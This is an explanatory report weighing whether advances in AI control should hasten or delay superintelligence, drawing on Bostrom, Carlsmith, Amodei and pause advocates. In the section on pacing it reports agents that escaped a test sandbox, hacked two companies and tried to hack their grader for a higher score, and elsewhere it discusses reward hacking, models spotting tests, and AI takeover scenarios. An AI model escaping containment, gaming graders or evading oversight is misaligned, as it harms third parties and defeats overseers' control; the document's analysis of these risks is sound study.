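# Whether Progress on Controlling Advanced AI Should Speed or Slow the Development of Superintelligence

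## What is being decided, and the terms needed

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Nobody has built it as of December 2026. Leading AI companies are trying to, and how fast they should go depends a good deal on control, which is the ability to make an AI system act as intended and to correct or stop it when it doesn't. If nobody could control a superintelligence, hurrying to build one would be hard to defend. It is much less clear whether progress on control should speed up or slow down development. A credible control method makes superintelligence less dangerous, which is a reason to build it sooner. But the method may also be a sign that safety research is working and that another year of it would reduce the danger further, which is a reason to wait.

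The question is at least two decades old. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether to delay or accelerate the development of superintelligence, and favoured building it "with great care, as soon as possible". Such care takes time, but Bostrom did not say how much.

### Superintelligence, control, alignment, containment

For Bostrom, a superintelligence must outdo people in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue fell short because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community also fall short. They can do things that no individual could, but they do much worse than a single person at many other tasks (the scientific community can't hold a conversation, for example).

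Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work about as well as humans. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that works far beyond human level. It also notes that other authors define these words differently. Readers therefore have reason to check which kind of system a control claim is about, because a method that works for AGI could fail for superintelligence.

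"Control" has several meanings. In engineering it means keeping a system's behaviour on course for a desired outcome despite disturbances. Casper and Mindermann use it more narrowly, to mean monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening where needed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people influenced by the safety organisation Redwood Research often use it more narrowly still, to mean making sure that an AI never has the option of causing a catastrophe.

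The broad sense of control given at the start covers all of these and more, and it can be divided by method into alignment and containment. *Alignment* gives an AI system the goals and dispositions its developers intend, for example by training a model so that it has no inclination to deceive its users. *Containment* limits what the system can do, whatever its goals, for example by running it on an isolated computer or having a second program block its suspicious actions.

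Bostrom thought in 2003 that containment alone would probably fail, because a superintelligence confined to an isolated machine with only a text interface might still persuade its handlers to release it. He thought it better to give the system good values from the start. Carlsmith is more open to containment and expects restricting a superintelligence's options to help somewhat. On this view, safety depends on an AI's options and motivations together, so a system with imperfect goals may do no great harm if its harmful options are blocked or unattractive.

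This report uses "control" broadly because the pace of development should depend on whether the system will do as people intend and whether they can stop it. A mixture of methods might achieve this even if no single method does. But the broad term can hide how little a developer has shown. If a developer's monitor catches every attempted sabotage in a test, the developer has learned something about containment but little about what the model would do with nobody watching.

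### Three decisions

Arguments about "slowing AI down" often conflate three decisions: how fast to develop capability, when to launch a finished system, and whether to build one at all.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which models how long it is worth waiting, separates development from launch with two variables. T<sub>agi</sub> is the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and T<sub>pause</sub> is any delay that people choose after that, so launch comes at T<sub>agi</sub> + T<sub>pause</sub>. A launch five years from now could follow five years of development and no pause, or four years of development and a one-year pause. In the second plan, researchers spend the last year studying the system they are about to launch. Bostrom calls this kind of plan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

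Competition and technical difficulty largely set the speed of development, and Bostrom doubts that anyone can change it much. But in some scenarios, a few company leaders or officials may be able to decide whether to pause before launch. How long they can pause depends on their *lead*, the time a rival would need to catch up if the leading developer stopped. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve during development, and it usually requires cooperation from more than one developer.

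Development and launch are harder to separate than the algebra suggests. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers first use their most capable models inside the company, without external oversight, for work that includes building new models and checking their safety. A superintelligence used this way could pose most of the dangers of a launch before any customer had access to it.

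Whether to build superintelligence at all is a further choice, and Carlsmith thinks that giving up some of its benefits, or delaying them for a long time, should remain an option. Some of those benefits might come from alternatives such as AI that does not act as an agent, AI with a narrow range of abilities, or technologies that enhance human thinking. Wanting to delay superintelligence is also different from wanting never to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban with no end date, but Bostrom thinks even they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

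A single advance in control can affect these decisions in opposite ways. For example, a containment method might let researchers study a finished superintelligence safely but be too restrictive for using it in the world. That could justify building the system sooner but launching it later than planned, so asking only whether the advance favours "speed" would give no useful answer.

### Level and rate

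*Catastrophe risk* is the probability that building or launching superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The *level* of safety progress (how low this risk is now) and its *rate* (how fast further work lowers the risk) both matter for timing.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimated both the level of risk and the rate at which research reduces it. McAleese guessed that if somebody had created superintelligence in 2022, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been about 50%, and that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about 50 years. These are openly guesses, but they illustrate why the two quantities need separate evidence. The level depends on what would happen with today's methods, while the rate depends on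 how many researchers there are, whether they have already used up the easy ideas, and how closely the systems they experiment on resemble the eventual superintelligence.

The *productivity* of safety research is the fraction of the remaining catastrophe risk that a month of research removes. An advance in control can change the level of risk, the productivity of research, or both, which is the main reason its implications for pace are puzzling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe risk is 20% and each month of research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. A month's delay then lowers risk by one percentage point. If a breakthrough cuts the risk to 4% and changes nothing else, another month lowers it by only 0.2 points, so waiting is worth a fifth as much. But if the breakthrough also gives researchers better tools, so that each month removes a quarter of the remaining risk,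 another month again lowers risk by a full point. The case for waiting that month is then as strong as it was before the breakthrough, even though the risk is much lower.

So "we have made great progress on control" does not settle whether to hurry. It could describe either breakthrough.

### State risk and step risk

Delay has a downside, which a second pair of terms helps to explain. *State risk* builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation. In a house with faulty wiring, for example, every further month brings another chance of fire. *Step risk* comes from each advance and does not depend on how long the advance takes. Crossing a busy road is a step risk because the danger lies in the crossing, and waiting at the kerb helps only if the pedestrian uses the time to look.

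The distinction seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which gives asteroids as a standard example of state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest example of step risk. State risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous state quickly, but step risk doesn't by itself favor going fast or slow. Moving slowly towards superintelligence reduces step risk only if people use the extra time to prepare.

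*Background risk* is the yearly risk of death, or of human extinction, that continues while superintelligence does not exist. It is a state risk, and it counts in favour of speed because a well-controlled superintelligence might greatly reduce it. Its size depends heavily on what is included. McAleese puts the extinction risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. If a year of alignment research lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the natural risk would be negligible by comparison and a year's delay would plainly be worth it. Human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens are much larger and harder to estimate. Background risk is also far higher if it includes ordinary deaths, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or somewhat under one per cent of everyone alive each year. The choice of which risks to include is partly ethical. A *person-affecting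 view* counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it gives their deaths great weight. An *impersonal view* also counts people who may exist later, depending on what is chosen, which makes extinction the main concern.

The two kinds of risk can also overlap. Bostrom points out that the world could become more dangerous once AI comes close to AGI, because of new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a war over who builds AGI first. If so, pausing at that point would mean waiting in more dangerous conditions than today's.

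### What full success would be

Carlsmith defines what it means to solve the alignment problem, which gives a standard for measuring a claimed advance. The definition builds on avoiding *loss of control*, a scenario in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and gain most of the power on Earth, leaving people dead or without a say. By this definition, people have solved the problem when they have avoided loss of control, have built superintelligent agents, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely elicit those agents' main beneficial abilities. Eliciting an ability means getting the AI to perform as it would if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way.

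A claim to have solved the problem can fall short on elicitation, and this is easy to miss. If developers can use a superintelligence safely only for research in mathematics, or only under extreme restrictions, they have in Carlsmith's terms "handled" the problem without solving it. If they never build superintelligent agents, they have "avoided" it. Either outcome can be good, but neither gives developers what Carlsmith most wants from superintelligence, which is safe help with the transition itself: making the next generation of AI safe (or learning that nobody can), and improving coordination among the people building it.

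The definition does not require AI that fully shares human values, or methods that would work for every more powerful system to come. Solving the problem in this sense would not necessarily make the world safe. One developer could solve it while a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere, or while careless rivals are close behind. The definition also excludes misuse. A dictator whose AI general invades a neighbour on his orders has not lost control of the AI. Even complete technical success at one company would therefore leave partly open the question of how fast to develop superintelligence.

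### A present decision

By December 2026 the strongest AI models work as autonomous agents, and Casper and Mindermann report that they outperform experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. AI also does a growing share of AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported productivity gains of about two to four times, but is very cautious about both figures.

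*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. If it accelerates, there could be little time to choose a pace of development. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Nobody knows whether it will, but if it does, a rule that people only start to negotiate at that point would come too late.

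Someone who has to judge a claimed advance in control can take the matter in this order:

1. Does the method extend to superintelligence? The evidence will nearly always come from one component, or from present systems that may behave differently under test. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the setting looks fake.
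2. How much catastrophe risk remains? This is the level, and it concerns the whole system as people would actually use it.
3. What would more time buy? A method that fails the first test may still have made research more productive, in which case the answer here could be "a lot". The gain has to be set against the background risk that builds up meanwhile.
4. How will others respond? Rivals may copy the method, race harder, or treat it as permission to take risks they had been avoiding.
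5. What rule should follow, for which of the three decisions, and would the people bound by it keep to it once keeping to it became expensive?

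## The case for building quickly once a control method is credible

Suppose researchers find a control method that holds up, and superintelligence is within reach. The argument for building it quickly then goes like this:

1. A superintelligence that does as people intend could cure most diseases and remove most other dangers to humanity.
2. Each year without one therefore has a cost, in deaths and in continued exposure to those dangers.
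3. A credible control method makes the catastrophe risk from superintelligence small.
4. So once such a method exists, waiting longer costs more than it saves.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because delay could prevent more deaths than it allows even when little risk remains. Suppose superintelligence still has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and one more month of research would halve it. In a world of about eight billion people, that month prevents 40 million deaths in expectation. About five million people die in an ordinary month, so waiting would be right even if superintelligence could have saved all of them. The argument works only if the remaining risk is very small, or if further research has nearly stopped lowering it.

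### Bostrom's argument and its condition

Bostrom made most of this argument in a 2003 paper on whether to accelerate or delay superintelligence. He found it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help with. He thought it could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans, either through molecular-scale medicine or by "uploading" them, which means reproducing the workings of a brain on a computer.

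But Bostrom favoured speed because of the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, not because of these benefits. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks whatever they do. They may still be able to choose which other risks they face. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. Superintelligence may protect people from nanotechnology if it comes first. Otherwise, they have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence as well.

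All of this assumes a superintelligence with good motivations. Bostrom thought that humanity's whole future might depend on the choice of its top-level goal, and his website now describes the paper as an argument for solving alignment before anyone creates superintelligence. He described several ways to fail. The builders might make a system that serves only them. Well-meaning programmers might make a mistake and build a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Or the system might deliver a world that people today would choose, but where they have permanently lost something essential to a good life.

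Bostrom also gave a reason to think that good motivations would last. A system whose top goal is to be friendly has no reason to replace that goal, because doing so would make friendly outcomes less likely. If that is right, developers have to give a system good motivations only once. But he limited the point to systems with an explicit and clearly identified top goal, and he recommended building superintelligence that way. Developers instead shape today's leading models by training them on examples and feedback, and nobody can point to where the finished model's goal is written down. Developers using these methods therefore need other evidence that a model's dispositions will stay the same as it becomes more capable.

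The first premise also has a gap. A small group could have complete control of a superintelligence and keep most of the benefits. Bostrom wanted every human to get a significant share, and thought that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. That gives the owners a reason to share, since they would give up little, but it doesn't show that they would. The case for speed needs a reason to expect them to share, and a control method doesn't provide one.

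### Protection from other technologies

McAleese addressed the question of order using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing existential catastrophe per century. Together with natural risks and other environmental damage, they add up to about 0.003% a year, which is far too little to justify hurrying. The risks from new technologies are much larger. For this century, Ord estimates 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. These combine to about 8%, close to his 10% estimate for AI.

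These dangers could be very hard for people to manage without a superintelligence's help. Only a few states have ever had nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology might eventually let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. McAleese suggests that preventing this could take universal surveillance or far better global coordination, and that an aligned superintelligence would probably improve humanity's chances.

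A little algebra shows how much depends on the control method. Let *a* be the risk from building superintelligence now, *b* the combined risk from the other technologies, and *a′* the risk from building superintelligence after those technologies have arrived. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the other dangers, so the total risk is *a*. If it comes last, the total is 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *a′*). Building it last is safer only if *a′* is less than (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With *b* at 8%:

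| Risk if built now | Building it last is safer only if its risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 2% | no level is low enough |

The first row uses McAleese's guess at the risk from a superintelligence built in 2022, which is high enough that almost any progress on safety would justify waiting. The last row uses 2%, an invented figure for the risk under a credible control method. If the risk were that low, no further safety research could make up for facing all the other dangers first. The best thing about the protection argument is that it explains why a control method could turn a good case for delay into a good case for speed.

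The table, though, compares building now with waiting until every other danger has passed, and hardly anyone proposes to wait that long. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year. Even if the remaining risk of catastrophe were only 2%, a year of research would need to remove just a twenty-fifth of it to be worth the wait. The 8% is surely not spread evenly, since the danger may arrive suddenly with a particular technology, and advanced AI may make some of these technologies arrive sooner. Still, the protection argument is a much better reason to avoid a delay of decades than to skip a year of tests.

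McAleese's main objection is that hurrying superintelligence to get the sequence right leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. Governments could also change the sequence by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy Bostrom calls *differential technological development*. This objection challenges the case against waiting, because people lose less by waiting for superintelligence if governments can hold back the most dangerous biotechnology. McAleese concedes that the necessary coordination may be difficult.

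### What a year of waiting costs

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If a well-controlled superintelligence could prevent most of them, delaying it by a year would lead to more deaths than almost any other decision in history. This lost-opportunity argument is simpler than the argument from other technologies and probably persuades more people.

If delaying superintelligence by a year pushes every later stage back by a year, people live through one extra year at the old death rate, even if new treatments take a long time to get through trials, factories and clinics. The delay causes fewer extra deaths only if superintelligence could not have prevented them, if other medical progress prevents them in the meantime, or if people use the delay to get trials and factories ready.

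The essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, on the discussion site LessWrong, weighs these deaths against the danger of failed alignment. It quotes Bostrom, who compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. The comparison is fair, but it supports waiting as well as hurrying. A patient whose illness progresses slowly may sensibly wait if surgeons are getting better at the operation every month. Once the operation is nearly safe, most of that reason for waiting is gone.

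Some advocates of speed add that the near-term effects of AI are the only ones anyone can predict. They argue that since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, claims about the next billion years should count for very little against the deaths of people alive today. This weakens arguments for caution that rest on the number of people who might live in the distant future. But the danger of extinction still counts, because the death of everyone now alive would also be a near-term effect. That danger is also not obviously harder to predict than the cures AI might produce, since both depend on AI having extraordinary abilities.

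The same people sometimes argue that people learn very little from delay. Cars, aircraft and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. It is reasonable to expect the same of present AI models, whose failures people can usually survive and study. The argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because a first serious failure might leave nobody to fix anything. McAleese warns that humanity is less likely to solve alignment if it gets only one attempt.

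Soares and Yudkowsky give the bluntest replies to the lost-opportunity argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They agree that people would die during a delay, but say superintelligence would kill those same people. They object because they think no one can make the risk small, not because they think waiting is harmless. Someone with a credible control method could therefore accept their reasoning and still want to hurry. Soares and Yudkowsky do want superintelligence eventually, but they reject "now or never" as a false choice and want people to take the time to do the job properly.

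In their other reply, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute how much harm waiting would do. Sick people might get much of what they need without superintelligence. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without it, and narrow AI, which works only on a limited kind of problem, could speed up that research. For people who will die before the cures arrive, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation, because they think an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain.

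Nobody has good numbers for how much of the benefit narrow AI could deliver. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI quickly became far better than people at predicting protein structures. That is encouraging, but knowing a protein's structure is an early step towards a drug. Advocates of speed argue that medicine depends on a whole economy of laboratories, manufacturers and hospitals, and that only AI able to do most kinds of work would accelerate all of it. In their view, general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can have the full benefit without the risk. If narrow AI and ordinary research could prevent a quarter of deaths during a delay, the harm from the delay would fall by about a quarter, which is a large gain but leaves most of the harm. Brain preservation would reduce it further if it worked, but nobody has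 yet revived a person from a preserved brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a chance at a cure, and nobody has asked the families either. This complaint would apply even if all four steps of the case for speed were correct, because it concerns who is entitled to take the risk. A credible control method makes it less pressing, since people object less to small risks, but some risk would remain and most of the world would still have had no say.

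### A chance that might not come back

Another argument against waiting is that a pause might become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the long-run improvement in computer chips (Moore's law) and on enormous growth in investment. Investment in turn depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum, and restarting would be difficult, so wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than taking even a moderate existential risk.

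On this account, though, Moore's law would continue during the pause, making the computing power needed for superintelligence cheaper until somebody could afford it without a boom. That might take decades, which would be a heavy loss for people who died in the meantime, but the delay would not be permanent. McAleese worries instead that if chips become cheap and powerful enough while development is paused, many more groups could build superintelligence, including poorly funded ones with no safety team.

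Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI development is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would probably not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. Grace seems right that a halt would not last forever, but it is less clear that it would not last thirty years. The worry is weakest when a credible control method already exists, because investors would then have an unusually good reason to return. The worry is also about a long halt across the whole industry, whereas one company that delays a finished system for three months of checks is unlikely to end investment in AI.

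Competition is another reason to link control to speed. In 2023 some people concerned with AI safety argued that a company or country that wants to win the race to AGI should spend far more on alignment. They reasoned that boards, governments and the public will not accept a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so whoever first shows that its system is safe will deploy first. This argument depends on boards and governments refusing unsafe systems, since otherwise a rival with no control method could launch first. The method would also have to convince sceptical outsiders, not just its developer.

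### When "some progress" stands in for "a credible method"

The case for speed depends on the risk of catastrophe being small, and people often apply it before that is true. They point to some progress on control, add that lives are lost with every year of waiting, and conclude that developers should hurry. The loss of life is real and the progress may be too, but neither establishes that the risk is now small.

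*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom's later work, argues that people may rationally proceed on the assumption that they will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters should not delay the benefits of AI. This argument relies on a control method that nobody has yet. People may find one, but a method found in ten years would not make a superintelligence built in two years safer. Confidence in an eventual solution is therefore, if anything, a reason to wait for it.

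As of November 2026, there is little sign that anyone has a credible method for controlling superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. The hope, as Patel describes it, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. Bensinger and colleagues are much more pessimistic, and expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Both views contradict the premise that the risk is already small.

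Christiano expects useful progress because developers can fix reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and can build better graders to judge the model's work. He thinks this will help for the next few generations of models. A company that did both could truthfully announce that its control methods had improved, but readers would learn almost nothing from the announcement about how much risk of catastrophe a superintelligence would still pose.

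A large reduction in risk can be mistaken for a low risk, so it helps to look only at the risk that remains. Suppose a new method cuts the risk of killing everyone from 50% to 40%, which might be the largest single advance in the history of the field. Launching at 40% would still kill about 3.2 billion people in expectation, as many as die in fifty years at the present rate.

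## The case for slowing down even as control improves

People who want to slow development often accept that control is improving, but think it isn't good enough yet, is improving too slowly, or would improve much further with more time. Some also worry about dangers that would remain even if control were perfect. A better control method could fully address some of these arguments but would strengthen others.

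### Each generation needs its own safety work

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that people need to develop advanced AI safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

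The argument for restraint is that developers need to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity before they build it, and this takes time even if AI systems do most of the work. Good progress won't matter if the next generation arrives before the work is finished. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, but still oppose slowing down, they are accepting that humanity will die in those scenarios.

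This argument shows that capability has to wait for safety work, but not that it has to go slower than it does now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation arrives every four months and each takes six months to make safe. After three generations, the developer is six months behind. If a new method cuts the work to three months, the developer can keep up, and the argument no longer gives a reason to slow down. That assumes the work will still take three months for the next generation, but it may get harder as systems become more capable. Someone also has to be able to tell when the work is done, so better control without better risk evaluation may only make developers more confident.

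### Whether capability is outrunning control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

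Amodei's other reason was an incident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei was struck that the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack their grader. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

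The evidence for the first reason is mixed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, reported that Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI's dedicated analysis, however, found a speed-up on most of its measures, so the answer seems to depend on what people measure and over which months.

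The second reason is more persuasive because it holds even without acceleration. As agents become more capable, the same fault does more harm. If better control halved the number of such incidents each year while the damage from each grew tenfold, expected damage would still grow fivefold. The figure of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's personal estimate, though, and one incident isn't enough to tell how fast control is improving.

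In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on AI companies to pace development together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of capability. This condition for ending a slowdown is hard to apply because the two kinds of progress have no common unit. It also leaves out the level of risk, which could still be a 40% chance of catastrophe after a year in which safety improved faster than capability.

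### Why productive research can be a reason to wait

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have done much with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

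Some direct evidence supports this claim about the productivity of safety research. In an experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for similar lengths of time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. The difference is large, but it comes from one project, on a problem where researchers could score the results, and answers to most questions about controlling a superintelligence are harder to score.

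If a month of research now removes much more risk than it used to, good results are a reason to wait for more of them, but also to expect a shorter wait. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, the minimum reduction in catastrophe risk that would justify another year of delay is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

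Using the 0.75% figure, suppose catastrophe risk starts at 20%. If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year lowers it by two percentage points, and waiting stays worthwhile for ten years. If each year removes half, the first year lowers it by ten percentage points, but waiting stays worthwhile for only four years. Faster research therefore strengthens the initial case for waiting, shortens the wait, and leaves a final risk of about 1% instead of 7%. Carlsmith expects the early years of a slowdown to be the most valuable because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements.

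If safety researchers learn most from capable models, as Amodei argues, then someone can always say that the next models will teach them more. In 2029, somebody might dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive to teach them much. The reply has to be that a sufficiently dangerous model may give nobody a chance to study it, so researchers should stop while the models are informative and still safe to handle. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, so people who use this argument should be able to say what they still expect to learn from the models they already have.

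### Dangers that control would not remove

Even if developers could make a superintelligence do exactly what they intended, they could intend something terrible. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else. The company might gain great economic power, or a large advantage in cyber operations and persuasion.

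Better control could increase the danger of someone using AI to seize power, because that person would need the AI to obey. A method that prevents a model from resisting its owner would also prevent it from refusing the owner's orders to help with a coup.

Control helps more against misuse by outsiders, because a developer can train a model to refuse their requests. But if defences take longer to develop than attacks, faster AI progress still leaves people less time to prepare. IFP notes that current models can design functional viral genomes and are significantly better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols.

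It is less clear that slowing down would help with these dangers. The extra time is useful only if people spend it on things like vaccines, security and laws about who may command the most powerful systems. Alignment researchers can at least run experiments to see whether a model's behaviour improves, but another year of debate about who should own a superintelligence might change nothing. Carlsmith also warns that a slowdown could concentrate power, depending on how governments enforce it. These dangers seem a better reason to set conditions on who launches a superintelligence, and under whose supervision, than to delay the launch by a fixed number of years.

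### Who wants to slow down, and until when

The largest group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

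The condition "will be done" is stricter than "can be done", because a working control method wouldn't meet it if developers were free to ignore the method. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes two signatories. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants scientists to learn how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, through misalignment or malicious use, so he would want evidence about misuse as well as control.

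The wording doesn't specify who would decide whether there is a consensus or how many people could dissent from it. Public approval may depend largely on scientists' judgement. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for much less. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The letter had 1,224 signatures when it appeared and more than 1,300 by August. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, although by one count only about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed.

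The letter's signatories want the option of slowing down but don't ask anyone to use it yet, so there is no slowdown that evidence about control could end. They disagree about whether one will be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, doesn't know whether it will ever be necessary. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed as Xerxes comes closest to naming the evidence that would matter. Xerxes says people can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Xerxes wants the option to slow down until they can.

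The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, wants development stopped. According to thezvi, Soares welcomed the July letter as progress but thought it should have mentioned an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Soares also doubts that any human security measures could contain a superintelligence that is improving itself. Showing MIRI a better monitoring system would be unlikely to change its position.

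It is harder to say what would justify going faster. Bensinger and colleagues tie their forecast of extinction to the field's present understanding and methods, which implies that a very different understanding could change it. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use the time gained by slowing down to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's researchers aren't clever enough to solve alignment. They would probably accept only a different science of AI, perhaps developed by different scientists.

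Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want training to stop. A successful evaluation would end the wait for that model. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is far too weak. In Häggström's analogy, a car is travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 when the driver ought to stop.

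Häggström later changed the 50 to 85. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered principles for legislation. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Over six generations, this would add up to twelve weeks. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, but it falls far short of the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

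### Replies to the case for slowing down

IFP finds empirical support for the first of three claims behind the July letter, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. The length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, and in a simple METR forecast, more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. IFP finds the second claim, that automation would pose serious risks, plausible but hard to measure. Full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if developers run short of data.

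The third claim is that the option to pace development is a good response. IFP considers the word "pacing" vague and suggests a definition. Under this definition, analysts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, to defences such as biosecurity, or to deploying existing AI more widely. Even then, capability might still improve much faster than it does today.

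This is a good answer to people who think slowing down means giving up the benefits of AI, because some benefits would arrive sooner. It is less complete as a plan for ending a slowdown, because the thresholds determine when to start moving resources but not how much safety research is enough to move them back.

Carlsmith supports restraint and gives a long list of ways it could do harm:

- Enforcing it worldwide might require a single international project or one country with overwhelming military power, either of which could abuse its position.
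- Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states.
- Everyone would spend longer exposed to background risk.
- AI progress could build up during the slowdown and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.
- A badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

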